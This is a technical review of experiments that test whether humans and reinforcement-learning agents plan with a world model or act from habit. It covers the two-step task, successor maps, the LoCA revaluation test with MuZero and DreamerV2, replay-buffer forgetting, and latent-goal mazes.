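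In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments comparing how people adapt to changed rewards and changed routes. Participants adapted better to changed rewards, as expected if they used a successor map. But they also adapted somewhat to changed routes, which a successor map alone does not explain, so a mixture of the map and planning fits their choices better. People also have trouble when new rewards call for a different choice partway along a route, according to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*. The map predicts visits under the old policy, so it underrates places that the old policy avoided.

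How people acquire such a map is still unclear. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed that people use the step-by-step update above without establishing that they do.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test provides decisive evidence only once per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, built a task in which the values of outcomes keep changing, so every trial provides evidence. The task has become the most widely used test of this kind for people.

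On each trial, a participant first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. These odds never change. Each screen offers two further options, which pay money with probabilities that drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the participant has to keep learning.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, unexpectedly lands on the blue screen and wins. An agent that only repeats rewarded choices becomes more likely to choose A again. A planner raises its estimate of the blue screen's value, and because B usually leads there, B gains more than A. If the estimate rises by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the value of B by 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07.

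| Previous trial | Agent that repeats rewarded choices | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
| Rare transition, win | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each. On average, participants were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, but the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The choices therefore showed signs of both strategies. The researchers then fitted a formula that mixes the two kinds of value:

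Q = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The median weight w on model-based values was 0.39, which leaves 0.61 for model-free values. The formula assumes that each person's weight stays constant throughout the experiment. A weight of 0.39 could therefore describe someone who blends both kinds of value on every choice or someone who plans on some trials and not on others.

The participants did the task in a brain scanner. Researchers had associated one region, the ventral striatum, with model-free learning, so Daw and colleagues expected its activity not to reflect the structure of the task. But the activity reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched the participants' choices. This is evidence against a clear division between planning and habit systems, at least in that region.

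### Habits that look like plans

Animals often give up on complicated strategies that earn little extra reward, so researchers simplified the two-step task for them. Akam and colleagues showed that the simplification can create false evidence of planning. In their version, each option leads to its usual state 80% of the time, and there is no further choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap.

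A simulated model-free agent that ignored transitions completely still produced the planner's pattern of staying and switching, because of how the analysis sorts the trials. Suppose the agent picks the better option half the time. It will then have picked the better option in 80% of the trials with a common transition and a win, but in only 20% of those with a rare transition and a win. When the agent picks the better option, its stored values usually already favour that option strongly, so it is likely to pick it again whatever happens. The comparison between common and rare transitions therefore partly reflects the agent's preferences before the trial began.

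Akam and colleagues fixed this problem by including in their statistical analysis whether each choice was the better option. The sign of planning then disappeared for the model-free agent but remained for the planner.

The correction fails for agents that represent the task in a cleverer way. One simulated agent treated the place of the last win or loss as a cue and acquired fixed responses through ordinary model-free learning, such as "after a win in state *a*, choose A" and "after a loss in state *a*, choose B". These responses produce the planner's pattern even in the corrected analysis, although the agent never considers where its options lead. It can be distinguished from a planner by looking at more past trials, because its choices depend only on the last trial, whereas a planner's depend on many earlier ones.

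A more capable agent keeps a running estimate of which state currently gives more reward and follows a fixed rule of choosing A when *a* seems better and B when *b* does. Its choices also depend on many past trials, and it collected about as much reward as the planner. The researchers could tell the two apart only by fitting a detailed model of each to the choices and comparing the fits, which works only if the experimenter has thought of the right alternative to planning.

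Both of these agents earned more than standard model-free agents on the simplified task, so training by reward favors such rules, and extensive practice on one unchanging task lets an agent learn them. A designer could expose the rules by reversing the transitions, so that A usually leads to *b*. A planner that learns of the reversal changes its first choice at once, while an agent following the fixed rules heads for the wrong state until it learns new ones.

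### Tasks on which planning does not pay

The original two-step task has a different weakness, which is that planning earns almost nothing extra. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found the same across a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness, and identified five causes:

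- The options pay at similar rates. With probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, two options differ by only about 0.17 on average.
- The payoffs drift so slowly that stored values can keep up with them.
- Rare transitions send a planner to the wrong screen on 30% of trials.
- Each screen offers two options, so both screens usually have a fairly good one, and it matters less which screen the participant reaches.
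- A win or a loss gives little information about an option's probability of paying, so the planner works from poor estimates.

Correcting any one of these made little difference, but correcting all of them strengthened the relationship between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

In the redesigned task, each trial begins with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a purple one. Each planet has one alien that gives between −4 and +5 points, and these rewards drift quickly. Suppose a participant earns a large reward on the red planet and then sees the other pair of ships. A planner immediately picks the ship that flies to the red planet. A model-free learner stores separate values for the ships in the second pair, and the reward has not changed them.

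Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online and gave each either the original task or the redesigned one. The median model-based weight was 0.27 on the original task and 0.48 on the redesigned one. People with higher weights earned more on the redesigned task (a correlation of 0.55) but not reliably more on the original (0.10). People may have planned more on the redesigned task because planning earned them more, but that task also had predictable transitions and negative payments, and the researchers acknowledge that either of these might have prompted more planning by itself.

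In the new design, the simple pattern of staying and switching no longer separates a model-free agent from one that mixes strategies, so the conclusion depends on fitting a model to the whole series of choices. An agent might also learn to treat the two ships that go to the red planet as the same object, store one value for both, and pass without looking ahead. The simplified task of Akam and colleagues also rewards planning, with a planner winning 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free agent 59.4%, but a participant can learn to anticipate when the task's states will swap.

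Training an artificial agent with reward also gives planning no advantage over a habit that earns as much. A designer can check for this before training by simulating a planner and several model-free agents on the proposed tasks and comparing their rewards.

### Practice that favours one strategy

*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether practice affects how much people plan later, using the spaceship task with 140 students. For the first 125 trials, one group saw a different pair of ships from the previous trial 80% of the time, so it helped to apply what they had learned from one pair to the other. The other group saw the same pair again 80% of the time and could do well by repeating whatever had just worked. Nobody told the students about this difference. Both groups then did 125 identical test trials, on which the pair changed half the time.

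In the test, the average model-based weight was 0.79 for the group that had practised with changing pairs and 0.67 for the other group. Because everyone took the same test, the difference must come from how the groups differed before it. But the evidence is not strong, because a direct analysis of the choices, without the mixture formula, found no reliable difference between the groups. Held and colleagues also leave open whether the first group looked ahead more or simply became better at treating equivalent ships alike.

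People's choices gave clearer evidence in a study of a new motor skill. In *The role of training variability for model-based and model-free learning*, Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor (2024) had people move a cursor across a grid with three keys. One key moved it right, one moved it up and to the left, and one moved it down and to the left, but participants had to discover which key did what. One group of 16 practised a single route from one start to one target, while another group of 16 practised with four pairs of start and target.

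After 260 trials, both groups reached their practised targets equally well. When the experimenters then introduced new pairs, the group with varied practice did about as well as before, but the group that had practised a single pair did much worse. Training scores alone would not have revealed this difference.

During training, the odd keys sometimes meant that the quickest route to a target began with a step that moved the cursor further from it. When the alternative was a step that moved the cursor closer but began a longer route, the group with varied practice chose the shorter route more than half the time, while the other group did no better than chance. A designer can build such choices into a training task to look for planning without interrupting the training.

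A follow-up experiment placed each new target just one key press away and gave no feedback, so the test required knowing the keys but not planning several steps ahead. The group trained on one pair still did worse, though better than chance. Its members either had learned less about the keys or were less able to use what they had learned.

An earlier version of *Learning generalizable visuomotor mappings for de novo skills*, by Velázquez-Vargas, Daw and Taylor, reports that model-based control gave way to model-free control when practice did not stay varied. They inferred this by fitting a mixture of strategies to participants' choices. In another of their experiments, sixteen people did 80 trials with varied pairs and then 1,000 trials with a single pair. Afterwards, they handled new targets about as well as they had before the 1,000 trials. The experiment could have missed a modest decline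 because it had so few people, but it suggests that someone can stop using a model and still have it available when the goal changes.

Making the keys unreliable also helped people trained on a single pair. When each press had a 20% chance of moving the cursor in a different direction, they did about as well on new targets as people with varied practice. A fixed series of key presses no longer worked, and stray moves took the cursor to squares it would not otherwise have visited. Random disturbances may therefore provide some of the benefit of varied goals, although people trained on a single pair still did somewhat worse on new targets than they had in training.

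### What recurrent networks do on the two-step task

Artificial networks can reproduce much of this behaviour, and experimenters can inspect them more closely than a brain. Wang and colleagues (*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, 2018) trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one moment to the next, on many episodes of a two-step task. Their model-free training algorithm adjusted the network's connections according to how far rewards differed from the network's predictions. They then froze the connections, so the network could adapt only through changes in its activity.

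Although the network was trained with a model-free method, its choices still showed the model-based planner's pattern of staying and switching. Its reward predictions also reflected the task's structure, much like the activity Daw and colleagues had found in the ventral striatum.

We can't tell from these choices how the network made them. It might predict which state each option leads to and compare the results. Or, like Akam and colleagues' more capable agent, it might keep track of which state is giving rewards and follow a fixed rule. A network trained over many episodes has plenty of opportunity to learn such a rule.

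Feher da Silva and Hare also argued in 2020 that people who seem model-free on the two-step task may be planning with a wrong model of it. For example, someone who believes that the odds of reaching each screen keep changing may respond to a rare transition in a way that the usual analysis classifies as model-free. A low model-based weight is therefore weak evidence that a person or an agent does not plan, unless the experimenter has checked what they believe about the task.

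An experimenter can learn more by disabling part of a network. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023), Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues built an agent from two recurrent networks of the same size that received the same observations. One network proposed an action and the other could override it. Training rewarded the agent for reaching its goals, but penalised complexity in the proposing network and any departure from that network's proposals.

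The researchers trained the agent to go to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often. The complete agent reached the rarer goal from any starting point. When they disabled the overriding network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the more common goal every time. The proposing network had learned a habit, which had not been visible before because the complete agent reached both goals.

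## Changing a reward in one place: the LoCA experiments

The two-step task inspired van Seijen and colleagues to design a revaluation test for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). Its simplest version is the small grid with two exits described earlier. The design also works in larger environments, including ones the agent sees only through camera images.

### The design

The environment has two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides, and reaching either one ends the episode. T1 pays a reward of 4, T2 pays 2, and nothing else pays. Around T1 is a small zone that the agent can enter but never leave. The experiment has three phases:

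1. The agent trains throughout the environment until its behaviour settles.
2. The experimenter cuts the reward at T1 from 4 to 1 and starts every training episode inside the zone, so the agent experiences the cut and nothing else.
3. The agent trains throughout the environment again, with T1 still paying 1. The experimenter records how much training it needs before it reliably goes to T2.

Nobody tells the agent that anything has changed. The reward at T2 is the same as before, so an agent that combines what it learned about T2 with the new reward at T1 should go to T2 from the first episode of phase 3.

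The one-way boundary prevents ordinary value learning from producing the same result. If the agent could leave the zone and return, each trip would lower the stored values of states a little further outside it. Because the agent can't leave, an agent with a table of stored values can correct only the values inside the zone.

How far the change should spread depends on the discount factor, which is 0.97 in the grid. An end point with twice the reward is the better choice as long as the extra steps to reach it reduce its value by less than half. Since 0.97²² is 0.51 and 0.97²³ is just under 0.50, the agent should take up to 22 extra steps to reach it. The grid is only 25 squares long and 4 wide, so in phase 1 the agent should head for T1 from almost everywhere.

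On a square 20 steps from T1 and 5 from T2, going to T1 is worth 4 × 0.97²⁰ = 2.18 before the cut, and going to T2 is worth 2 × 0.97⁵ = 1.72. After the cut, going to T1 is worth only 0.54. T2's reward is now twice T1's, so the best choice reverses on almost every square outside the zone. With a discount factor of 0.9, the larger reward would be worth at most 6 extra steps. An agent near either end would then be right to choose the nearer end point both before and after the cut, so starting it there would not show whether it had adapted to the change.

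### Scores in the grid

During phase 3, van Seijen and colleagues regularly paused training and ran ten episodes from the middle of the grid. They counted the fraction f that reached T2 within 40 steps and computed

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that fails every evaluation for 10,000 steps and then passes all the rest has a regret of 10,000. The table gives regret in thousands of steps, both for learners that began the final task from scratch and for learners that had been through the first two phases.

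| Learner | From scratch | After phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 7.3 | 0 |
| Model predicting 1 step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Model predicting 2 steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Model predicting 5 steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Sarsa(λ), model-free | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Q-learning, model-free | 68.3 | 39.5 |

The full planner recomputes every value from its model at each step, so it went to T2 immediately. The learner with the 1-step model updates only the value of the square it is on. This weaker planning is enough to explain its score of 1.7, because van Seijen and colleagues got the same score when they gave the full planner's model to a learner that planned this way.

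Predicting further ahead helped the agents learn a single task but made them worse at adapting to the change. Of the three models, the 5-step model learned the task fastest from scratch, but it gained nothing from two phases of earlier training. The two models that predicted furthest ahead both did worse than Sarsa(λ), which has no model.

### Predictions that depend on the old policy

A 1-step model predicts where a move leads, whatever the agent does afterwards. A 2-step model predicts where the agent will be after that move and the next one, so its prediction depends on the agent's policy. By the end of phase 1, that policy is to walk to T1.

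Suppose T1 is at the left end of a corridor and T2 is at the right. From square 10, a step right followed by the policy's usual step left returns the agent to square 10. The model therefore learns that stepping right leaves the agent on square 10, while stepping left takes it to square 8. These predictions are accurate in phase 1. Once T1 loses its value, the agent needs a route to T2, but no chain of these predictions leads further right. The agent cannot correct them in phase 2 because it never leaves the zone.

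A successor map can mislead an agent in the same way, because it predicts visits over the whole future under one policy. On the square 20 steps from T1 and 5 from T2, a map learned by always walking to T1 contains 0.54 for T1 and 0 for T2. After the reward at T1 is cut to 1, the map gives the square a value of 0.54 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0.54, although walking to T2 is worth 1.72. Even if the agent knows the reward at T2, it multiplies that reward by zero and keeps going to T1.

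This qualifies the earlier result that an agent with a successor map can adapt to changed rewards. In the latent-learning simulation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, random exploration had given the agent a map of the whole maze. An agent with such a map could still fail LoCA, because the value of an end point depends on how soon random wandering would reach it, so distant end points get much lower values. With a single reward, the values still lead the agent to it, but with two, the agent may choose the nearer, smaller one.

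*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) shows how much adapting to a moved goal depends on exploration. In its experiment, the goal moved around the four corners of a 10 × 10 grid. An agent that used a successor map and always made 30% of its moves at random learned to reach the first goal, but hit the 200-step limit when the goal moved. When the agent instead moved randomly after each change and gradually returned to following its values, its episodes averaged 34.5 steps, compared with 99.5 for Q-learning. The old map helped the agent relearn, but it still had to adjust the map to each new policy.

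### MuZero on Mountain Car

Van Seijen and colleagues also tested MuZero, a program that had recently set records on Atari games. It learns a model and uses that model to search through possible futures before each move. They tested it on Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom with the cart almost at rest. Near the top, every action pushed the cart towards T1, which created the one-way zone.

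MuZero's regret was between 2.2 and 6.1 thousand steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7.3 thousand for Sarsa(λ). MuZero adapted faster than this model-free learner but more slowly than the planner, which had zero regret, even though the task is far simpler than most Atari games. The 2.2 figure somewhat overstates how well MuZero adapts, because the researchers chose that setting by its score on this same test. Doubling the number of simulated futures per move made little difference.

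They suspected that MuZero's predictions depended too much on its old policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) later supported this suspicion by showing that MuZero's model was poor at evaluating policies unlike the one that had gathered its data, so MuZero could not plan effectively from scratch.

### Replacing the score with a pass or a fail

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, kept the design but dropped the regret score. They objected mainly to measuring agents in phase 3, when they can visit the whole environment. Most learners will eventually correct themselves there, and how fast they do so is weak evidence that they use a model, just as learning speed is on a single task.

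A score of zero is definite evidence about an agent, but the size of a score above zero is little guide to how model-based the agent is. When van Seijen and colleagues cut the step size of Sarsa(λ) to a tenth, its regret rose from 14.9 thousand to 134.8 thousand, although it was no less model-based than before. A learner that had a model but planned weakly, and had ten times as many states because of an irrelevant variable, scored 15.7 thousand, almost the same as Sarsa(λ) with its original step size.

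Wan and colleagues also objected on practical grounds that the score depends on where the evaluation episodes start and how long the agent has to reach T2. They added that in an environment with random movement, even a perfect agent sometimes reaches the wrong end point, so a score of zero isn't guaranteed.

Their version measures the average return during phase 2. Learning is switched off for each evaluation, and episodes usually start anywhere in the environment. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible return in both of the first two phases, and fails if it does so only in phase 1. If it never does so in phase 1, the test is inconclusive. Phase 3 becomes an optional check on whether the agent can learn the changed task at all.

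They tried this on the grid, with a quarter of all moves going in a random direction. Three learners with models did about equally well in phase 1, but the only one that passed had a 1-step model and updated the values of squares picked at random from the whole grid. A learner with the same kind of model that updated only the square it was on failed, because it stayed inside the zone throughout phase 2. This kind of planning had scored 1.7 under the old system, which made it look close to passing. The learner with a 2-step model also failed.

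Both learners failed, mostly moving back and forth and earning nothing. Sarsa(λ) also failed, but it still went to T1 and collected the reward of 1 there, so its average return was higher than theirs. Among agents that fail phase 2, a higher return therefore does not show that an agent is more model-based.

Wan and colleagues think outdated values also explain part of MuZero's result. MuZero searches only a few steps ahead and relies on stored values beyond that, but an end point in Mountain Car is 80 to 120 steps away. It trains those values partly on targets that it saved when it visited each state and does not recompute. During phase 2, the targets for states outside the zone still reflect a reward of 4 at T1.

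### Why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed

The agents PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn to predict what happens next from camera images. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good series of actions before it acts, while DreamerV2 trains a policy on imagined experience. Wan and colleagues tested both on a version of Reacher, a task in which the agent steers a two-jointed arm to a target. They put T1 and T2 in opposite corners and sealed off the area around T1. Neither agent adapted in phase 2, even after a search for better settings.

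The problem was the agents' training data. Both agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train their models on random samples from it. After the reward at T1 changes from 4 to 1, a large buffer still holds many visits from before the change. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer still predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1 at the end of phase 2, which is the average of equal numbers of 4s and 1s. A model that averages its data in this way will rate T1 below T2 only when more than two-thirds of the stored visits to T1 date from after the change.

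When Wan and colleagues instead emptied the buffer between phases, DreamerV2 learned the new reward at T1, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. Neural networks are prone to this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, because they use the same connections for old and new data, so training on new data destroys what they learned from the old.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found that intermediate buffer sizes worked best for Q-learning, but no size that Wan and colleagues tried was good enough when they tested a simpler neural agent on Mountain Car. On an 8 × 8 grid, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues saw agents with the two largest buffers come close to the best return early in phase 2. These agents would have passed if the test had ended then, but they got worse as new data pushed out the old.

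Wan and colleagues thus identify four causes of failure:

- The agent updates values only for the states it is visiting.
- Its model's predictions depend on its old policy.
- A large replay buffer keeps outdated experience.
- With a small buffer, a neural network forgets places the agent has not visited recently.

An agent can therefore use a model constantly and still not behave in a model-based way. According to Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, designers usually build such agents to learn one unchanging task quickly, which only requires the model to be accurate along the agent's current route.

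An agent that fails may still be planning, because going to T1 is a sensible plan if it predicts a reward of 2.5 there and 2 at T2. The researchers could tell a wrong model from bad planning only by mapping the rewards that the agents predicted at each position.

### Attempts to fix it

Wan and colleagues first passed the test with an agent that had no neural network. It was based on Dyna, which updates stored values using steps generated by a learned model. Their version represents each state by a few features out of a large set, so learning about one place barely affects predictions about others. It also plans from states the agent has visited, whereas the older version planned from artificial ones and failed. The new version passed on Mountain Car even when half of the agent's actions had random effects, but it failed when neural networks replaced the sparse features.

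Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues then changed which experience the replay buffer discards. Their buffer discards the oldest experience from the neighbourhood of the newest, rather than the oldest overall as an ordinary buffer does. In phase 2, new experience of T1 therefore replaces old experience of T1, while old experience of T2 stays. They identify neighbouring states with a separate network, which learns from an initial period of random movement to give similar codes to states that are one action apart.

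With this buffer, the neural version of Dyna passed on Mountain Car and on the 8 × 8 grid, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 passed on Reacher. DreamerV2 also passed when the targets moved between episodes. On Mountain Car the buffer held about 30,000 steps, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. So the earlier failures were not caused by an inherent limit of neural networks with models. But reaching a target in Reacher takes only about 25 actions, and random movement was enough to explore all of these environments. The researchers warn that longer tasks may need better planning as well.

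*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the model instead. Its agent groups states by reward, and in these tests it always formed three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. A classifier detects rewards that don't fit the agent's past experience. When one appears, the agent deletes its old data for that group and retrains only the matching part of the model. It adapted much faster than agents with the selective buffer. Keeping three complete models took three times the memory and computing time, but a single network with three separate reward predictors needed about as much as an ordinary agent.

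This agent's design matches the test almost too closely, since LoCA changes the reward at one of two rewarding places, and the agent sorts places by reward and looks for a reward that has changed. Alver and colleagues acknowledge that the agent needs good early exploration and a good measure of which states are similar. The agent's success shows that dividing a model can preserve the parts that are still accurate, but not that an agent could find the right divisions in an environment where rewards reveal less of the structure.

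Passing is also weaker evidence of a world model if the agent has experienced the change before. An agent with a memory that lasts across episodes, trained on hundreds of such reward cuts, could pass with the rule "if T1 gives a reward of 1, go to T2", much like the fixed rules for the two-step task. That rule doesn't require an internal world model, although Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call this kind of adaptation impossible without one.

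### Random rewards and a slippery floor

Alver and colleagues also made two harder versions of the test. In LoCA1, rewards vary randomly around their usual averages, even where the average is zero, so a single surprising reward no longer proves that something has changed. LoCA2 adds a slippery floor in the zone around T1 during phase 2, with a 20% chance of slipping. Agents with divided models and agents with the selective buffer again adapted in both versions, and those with divided models were again faster.

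LoCA2 is a weak test of whether an agent can learn changed movement, though, because the slippery floor hardly alters the best choice. The agent should still go to T2 from outside the zone, and it can still only go to T1 from inside. The single-network agent adapted even though it could not have updated its predictions of movement, since it freezes everything except one reward predictor after it detects a change.

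A stronger version would change a route that matters, as shutting the door does in the lamp maze. This would also be harder for the selective buffer. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that a change in movement also changes the distances between states, so the agent would have to keep relearning which states are neighbours.

### Newer agents

Recent work has focused more on keeping old skills than on revising outdated knowledge. *ARROW* (2026), which builds on DreamerV3, gives half of its replay buffer to recent experience and half to a random sample of everything the agent has seen. This helps the agent remember Atari games it learned earlier. In LoCA, however, the random sample would preserve visits to T1 from when the reward there was 4, which the agent needs to forget.

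*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) comes closer to what LoCA requires. Its learner keeps a separate history for each part of its model, including movement and rewards, and can drop old data for just the parts that have changed. But it is told when each new period begins, whereas an agent in LoCA has to detect the change itself.

In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a review of agents that keep learning throughout their lives, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) conclude that several newer methods preserve what a model has learned across a series of tasks. The experiments do not show whether an agent can revise relations that have changed while keeping those that still hold. Meinert and colleagues also consider LoCA too narrow to settle this, because it changes one reward and restarts the environment after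 each episode.

Even an accurate world model may not keep an agent from forgetting earlier tasks. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three types of agent on simulated parking tasks and found forgetting in all of them, including one with a world model. It suggests that the model may have carried over between tasks while the policy stayed specific to each task.

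*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tested this possibility in agents of the DreamerV3 family. After training on a series of tasks with a buffer that kept all their experience, the agents could no longer perform the old tasks, although their models still predicted those tasks' rewards and endings correctly. The researchers then froze the model and tried to restore a lost skill using only imagined experience. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents' usual way of learning from the model, failed in all three runs, but training the policy to copy the best imagined attempts worked in all three. This required no new steps in the real environment, so the model still held enough information to recover the skill.

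## Sending agents to goals they were never trained on

The DreamerV3 agents still had knowledge of old tasks that they could no longer do. A latent-goal test checks for a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in a task the agent has never done. The experimenter sends the agent to a place it often passed in training but never had to reach. Only the goal is new, as it was for the rats that first found food in a maze they had already explored.

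### Five objects the agent only passes

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built this test for neural networks in *Latent learning*. Each of their mazes is a fixed grid of rooms containing 20 objects. During training, they send the agent to 15 of the objects, and it passes the other 5, the latent goals, many times on the way. An object that is latent in one maze is a training goal in others, so an agent that fails to fetch it where it is latent can't simply have misunderstood the instruction.

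The agent sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it. Each room has 3 × 3 floor squares, so from the middle of a room the agent sees only that room and its walls. It usually has to set off before it can see the goal.

In one version, the agent sees images and learns from reward in 3,072 mazes of 49 rooms each. Some mazes come up far more often than others, and the most common one appears in about 12% of episodes. The agent gets five goals per episode, one after another, in the same maze. In the other version, a network learns by imitation in 100 equally common mazes of 25 rooms each. It reads the maze as text characters and learns to predict both the observations and the moves along the best routes.

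Both kinds of agent did much worse on latent objects than on training objects approached from new starting squares. They still found some latent objects, because an agent that searches the maze will come across some by chance. A score above zero is therefore not evidence of latent learning. To measure how much searching contributes, a designer could send the same agent to objects in mazes it has never entered. It searches equally well there, so any advantage in a familiar maze must come from what it learned about that maze.

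The position of the latent object matters too. If it stands beside a training goal, the agent can find it by going to that goal and looking around. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar effect in a test with written facts. Their network could often infer a fact missing from its training because similar things shared the same properties, and it did worse when they reduced these associations.

### A code that a network can recite but not use

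The maze scores do not show whether an agent remembers where the latent objects are. Lampinen and colleagues tested memory and its use separately in a simpler task. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 4,096 codebooks. Each codebook has a name and lists a replacement for each of 40 symbols.

For each codebook, the training data contained one document with the full list, 64 with a message and its encoded version, and 64 with the list and an encoded message. Some codebooks had symbols that appeared in the list but never in a message. These symbols correspond to the objects that the maze agent passes but never has to fetch.

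After training, the network could recite the whole list when given the codebook's name, including the unused symbols. It could also encode messages made of the unused symbols when it was given the list, and messages made of the other symbols from memory. But it scored close to zero when it had to encode the unused symbols from memory.

The network could recite the replacements it needed, so missing knowledge cannot explain this failure. It had learned to use some replacements for encoding and others only for reciting. A network that wrote out the list before encoding the message might well succeed, because it could then refer to the list.

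### Putting past episodes back in view

Lampinen and colleagues tested a remedy based on this difference. Before each task, in both training and testing, they put records of past episodes into the network's context, which is the input available to it when it chooses an action, as opposed to what its connections store. At least one episode contained information relevant to the task, and in most experiments the others were distractors.

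With this help, the network encoded the unused symbols very well. In both versions of the maze, agents reached significantly more latent objects than before, but still far fewer than training objects. The researchers think agents still fell short because they have to carry out a long series of moves, whereas the coding task only requires looking up separate facts.

The benefit depended on what the episodes contained. In a test on reversing facts, such as working out who taught Aristotle from "Plato taught Aristotle", retrieving irrelevant documents did not help, and neither did training on much larger batches of data without retrieval.

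The researchers selected the relevant episodes themselves, so the experiments show what an agent can do with the right memory, not whether it can find that memory. The imitation version helped the agent even more by retrieving only journeys through the same maze that had passed the goal and had started at or near the agent's present position. An agent could get most of the way by copying the old journey until the goal came into view. Retrieving journeys that started elsewhere would make the test harder, because the agent would have to work out how to reach the old route from its own position.

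Agents that work from stored experience risk simply copying it. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes robot-control agents that used a fixed memory of earlier attempts. They failed in 93 of 510 test episodes, and in 41 of those failures they reused stored coordinates. On a nut-tightening task, they relied on stored coordinates in all 14 of their successes. A test may therefore reward copying if its layout is similar to the layout in the earlier attempts.

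### Why an episode needs more than one task

When Lampinen and colleagues gave reward-trained agents one goal per episode instead of five, retrieval no longer enabled the agents to reach latent objects. They still did well on the training objects, so the problem didn't show in their ordinary scores.

An episode with several goals teaches an agent to use what it observed while pursuing one goal to reach another. While looking for a red ball, the agent may pass a blue pyramid, and if the pyramid is the next goal, remembering where it was brings a reward. With only one goal per episode, the agent never gets this practice within an episode. The retrieved episodes could teach the same skill, but the agent gains less from using them if it can already find its training goals from what it has stored.

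The same thing happened with text. Networks with retrieval scored only about 12% on the reversed facts and 6% on the unused code symbols when no training documents showed how to use information within a single document.

The number of mazes also mattered. With 100 training mazes instead of 3,072, an agent trained by reward did poorly on latent objects even with retrieval and five goals per episode. The imitation agents benefited from retrieval with only 100 mazes and one goal per episode. Lampinen and colleagues do not know why the results differ, but the imitation agents had an easier task, because they followed a journey that began nearby. A designer who wants to test whether agents can use old experience for new goals should at least include training episodes that require agents to do so.

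### Exploring before there is any reward

In the latent gridworld, agents learn about some objects while pursuing others. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) removed task rewards from the first stage of training. Their agents explored out of curiosity. They earned an artificial reward when they had not yet learned to predict a fixed property of an observation, which usually meant that the observation was unfamiliar. The researchers then introduced a task reward and continued training.

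They compared a version of MuZero with a model-free Q-learning agent built from the same network parts, and tried each agent in each of the two stages. The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as gathering materials and making tools. Every episode takes place in a newly generated world, so an agent can carry over knowledge of how the game works but not a map.

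The table gives results after a million steps with the task reward. The score combines the success rates for all achievements, giving weight to rare ones, while the reward mostly counts the achievements the agent unlocks per episode.

| Exploration stage | Task stage | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
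| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

The agent that used a model in both stages clearly did best. The order of the other agents depends on the measure. The agent that explored with a model and then continued without one had the second-highest score but the lowest reward. It had to discard its model between stages because the model-free learner could not use it.

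The best agent also beat DreamerV3, which scored 14.5, but DreamerV3 did not have the 150 million steps of prior exploration that the best agent had. Human experts scored 50.5.

Walker and colleagues reset different parts of the best agent's network before the task stage to find out what it had carried over. Performance fell when they reset the model, and fell further when they also reset the policy learned during exploration. Resetting the accompanying estimates of reward and value made little difference. So the agent benefited both from knowing how the game worked and from having learned useful ways to act in it. Better transfer by a model-based agent can therefore reflect its learned policy as well as its world model.

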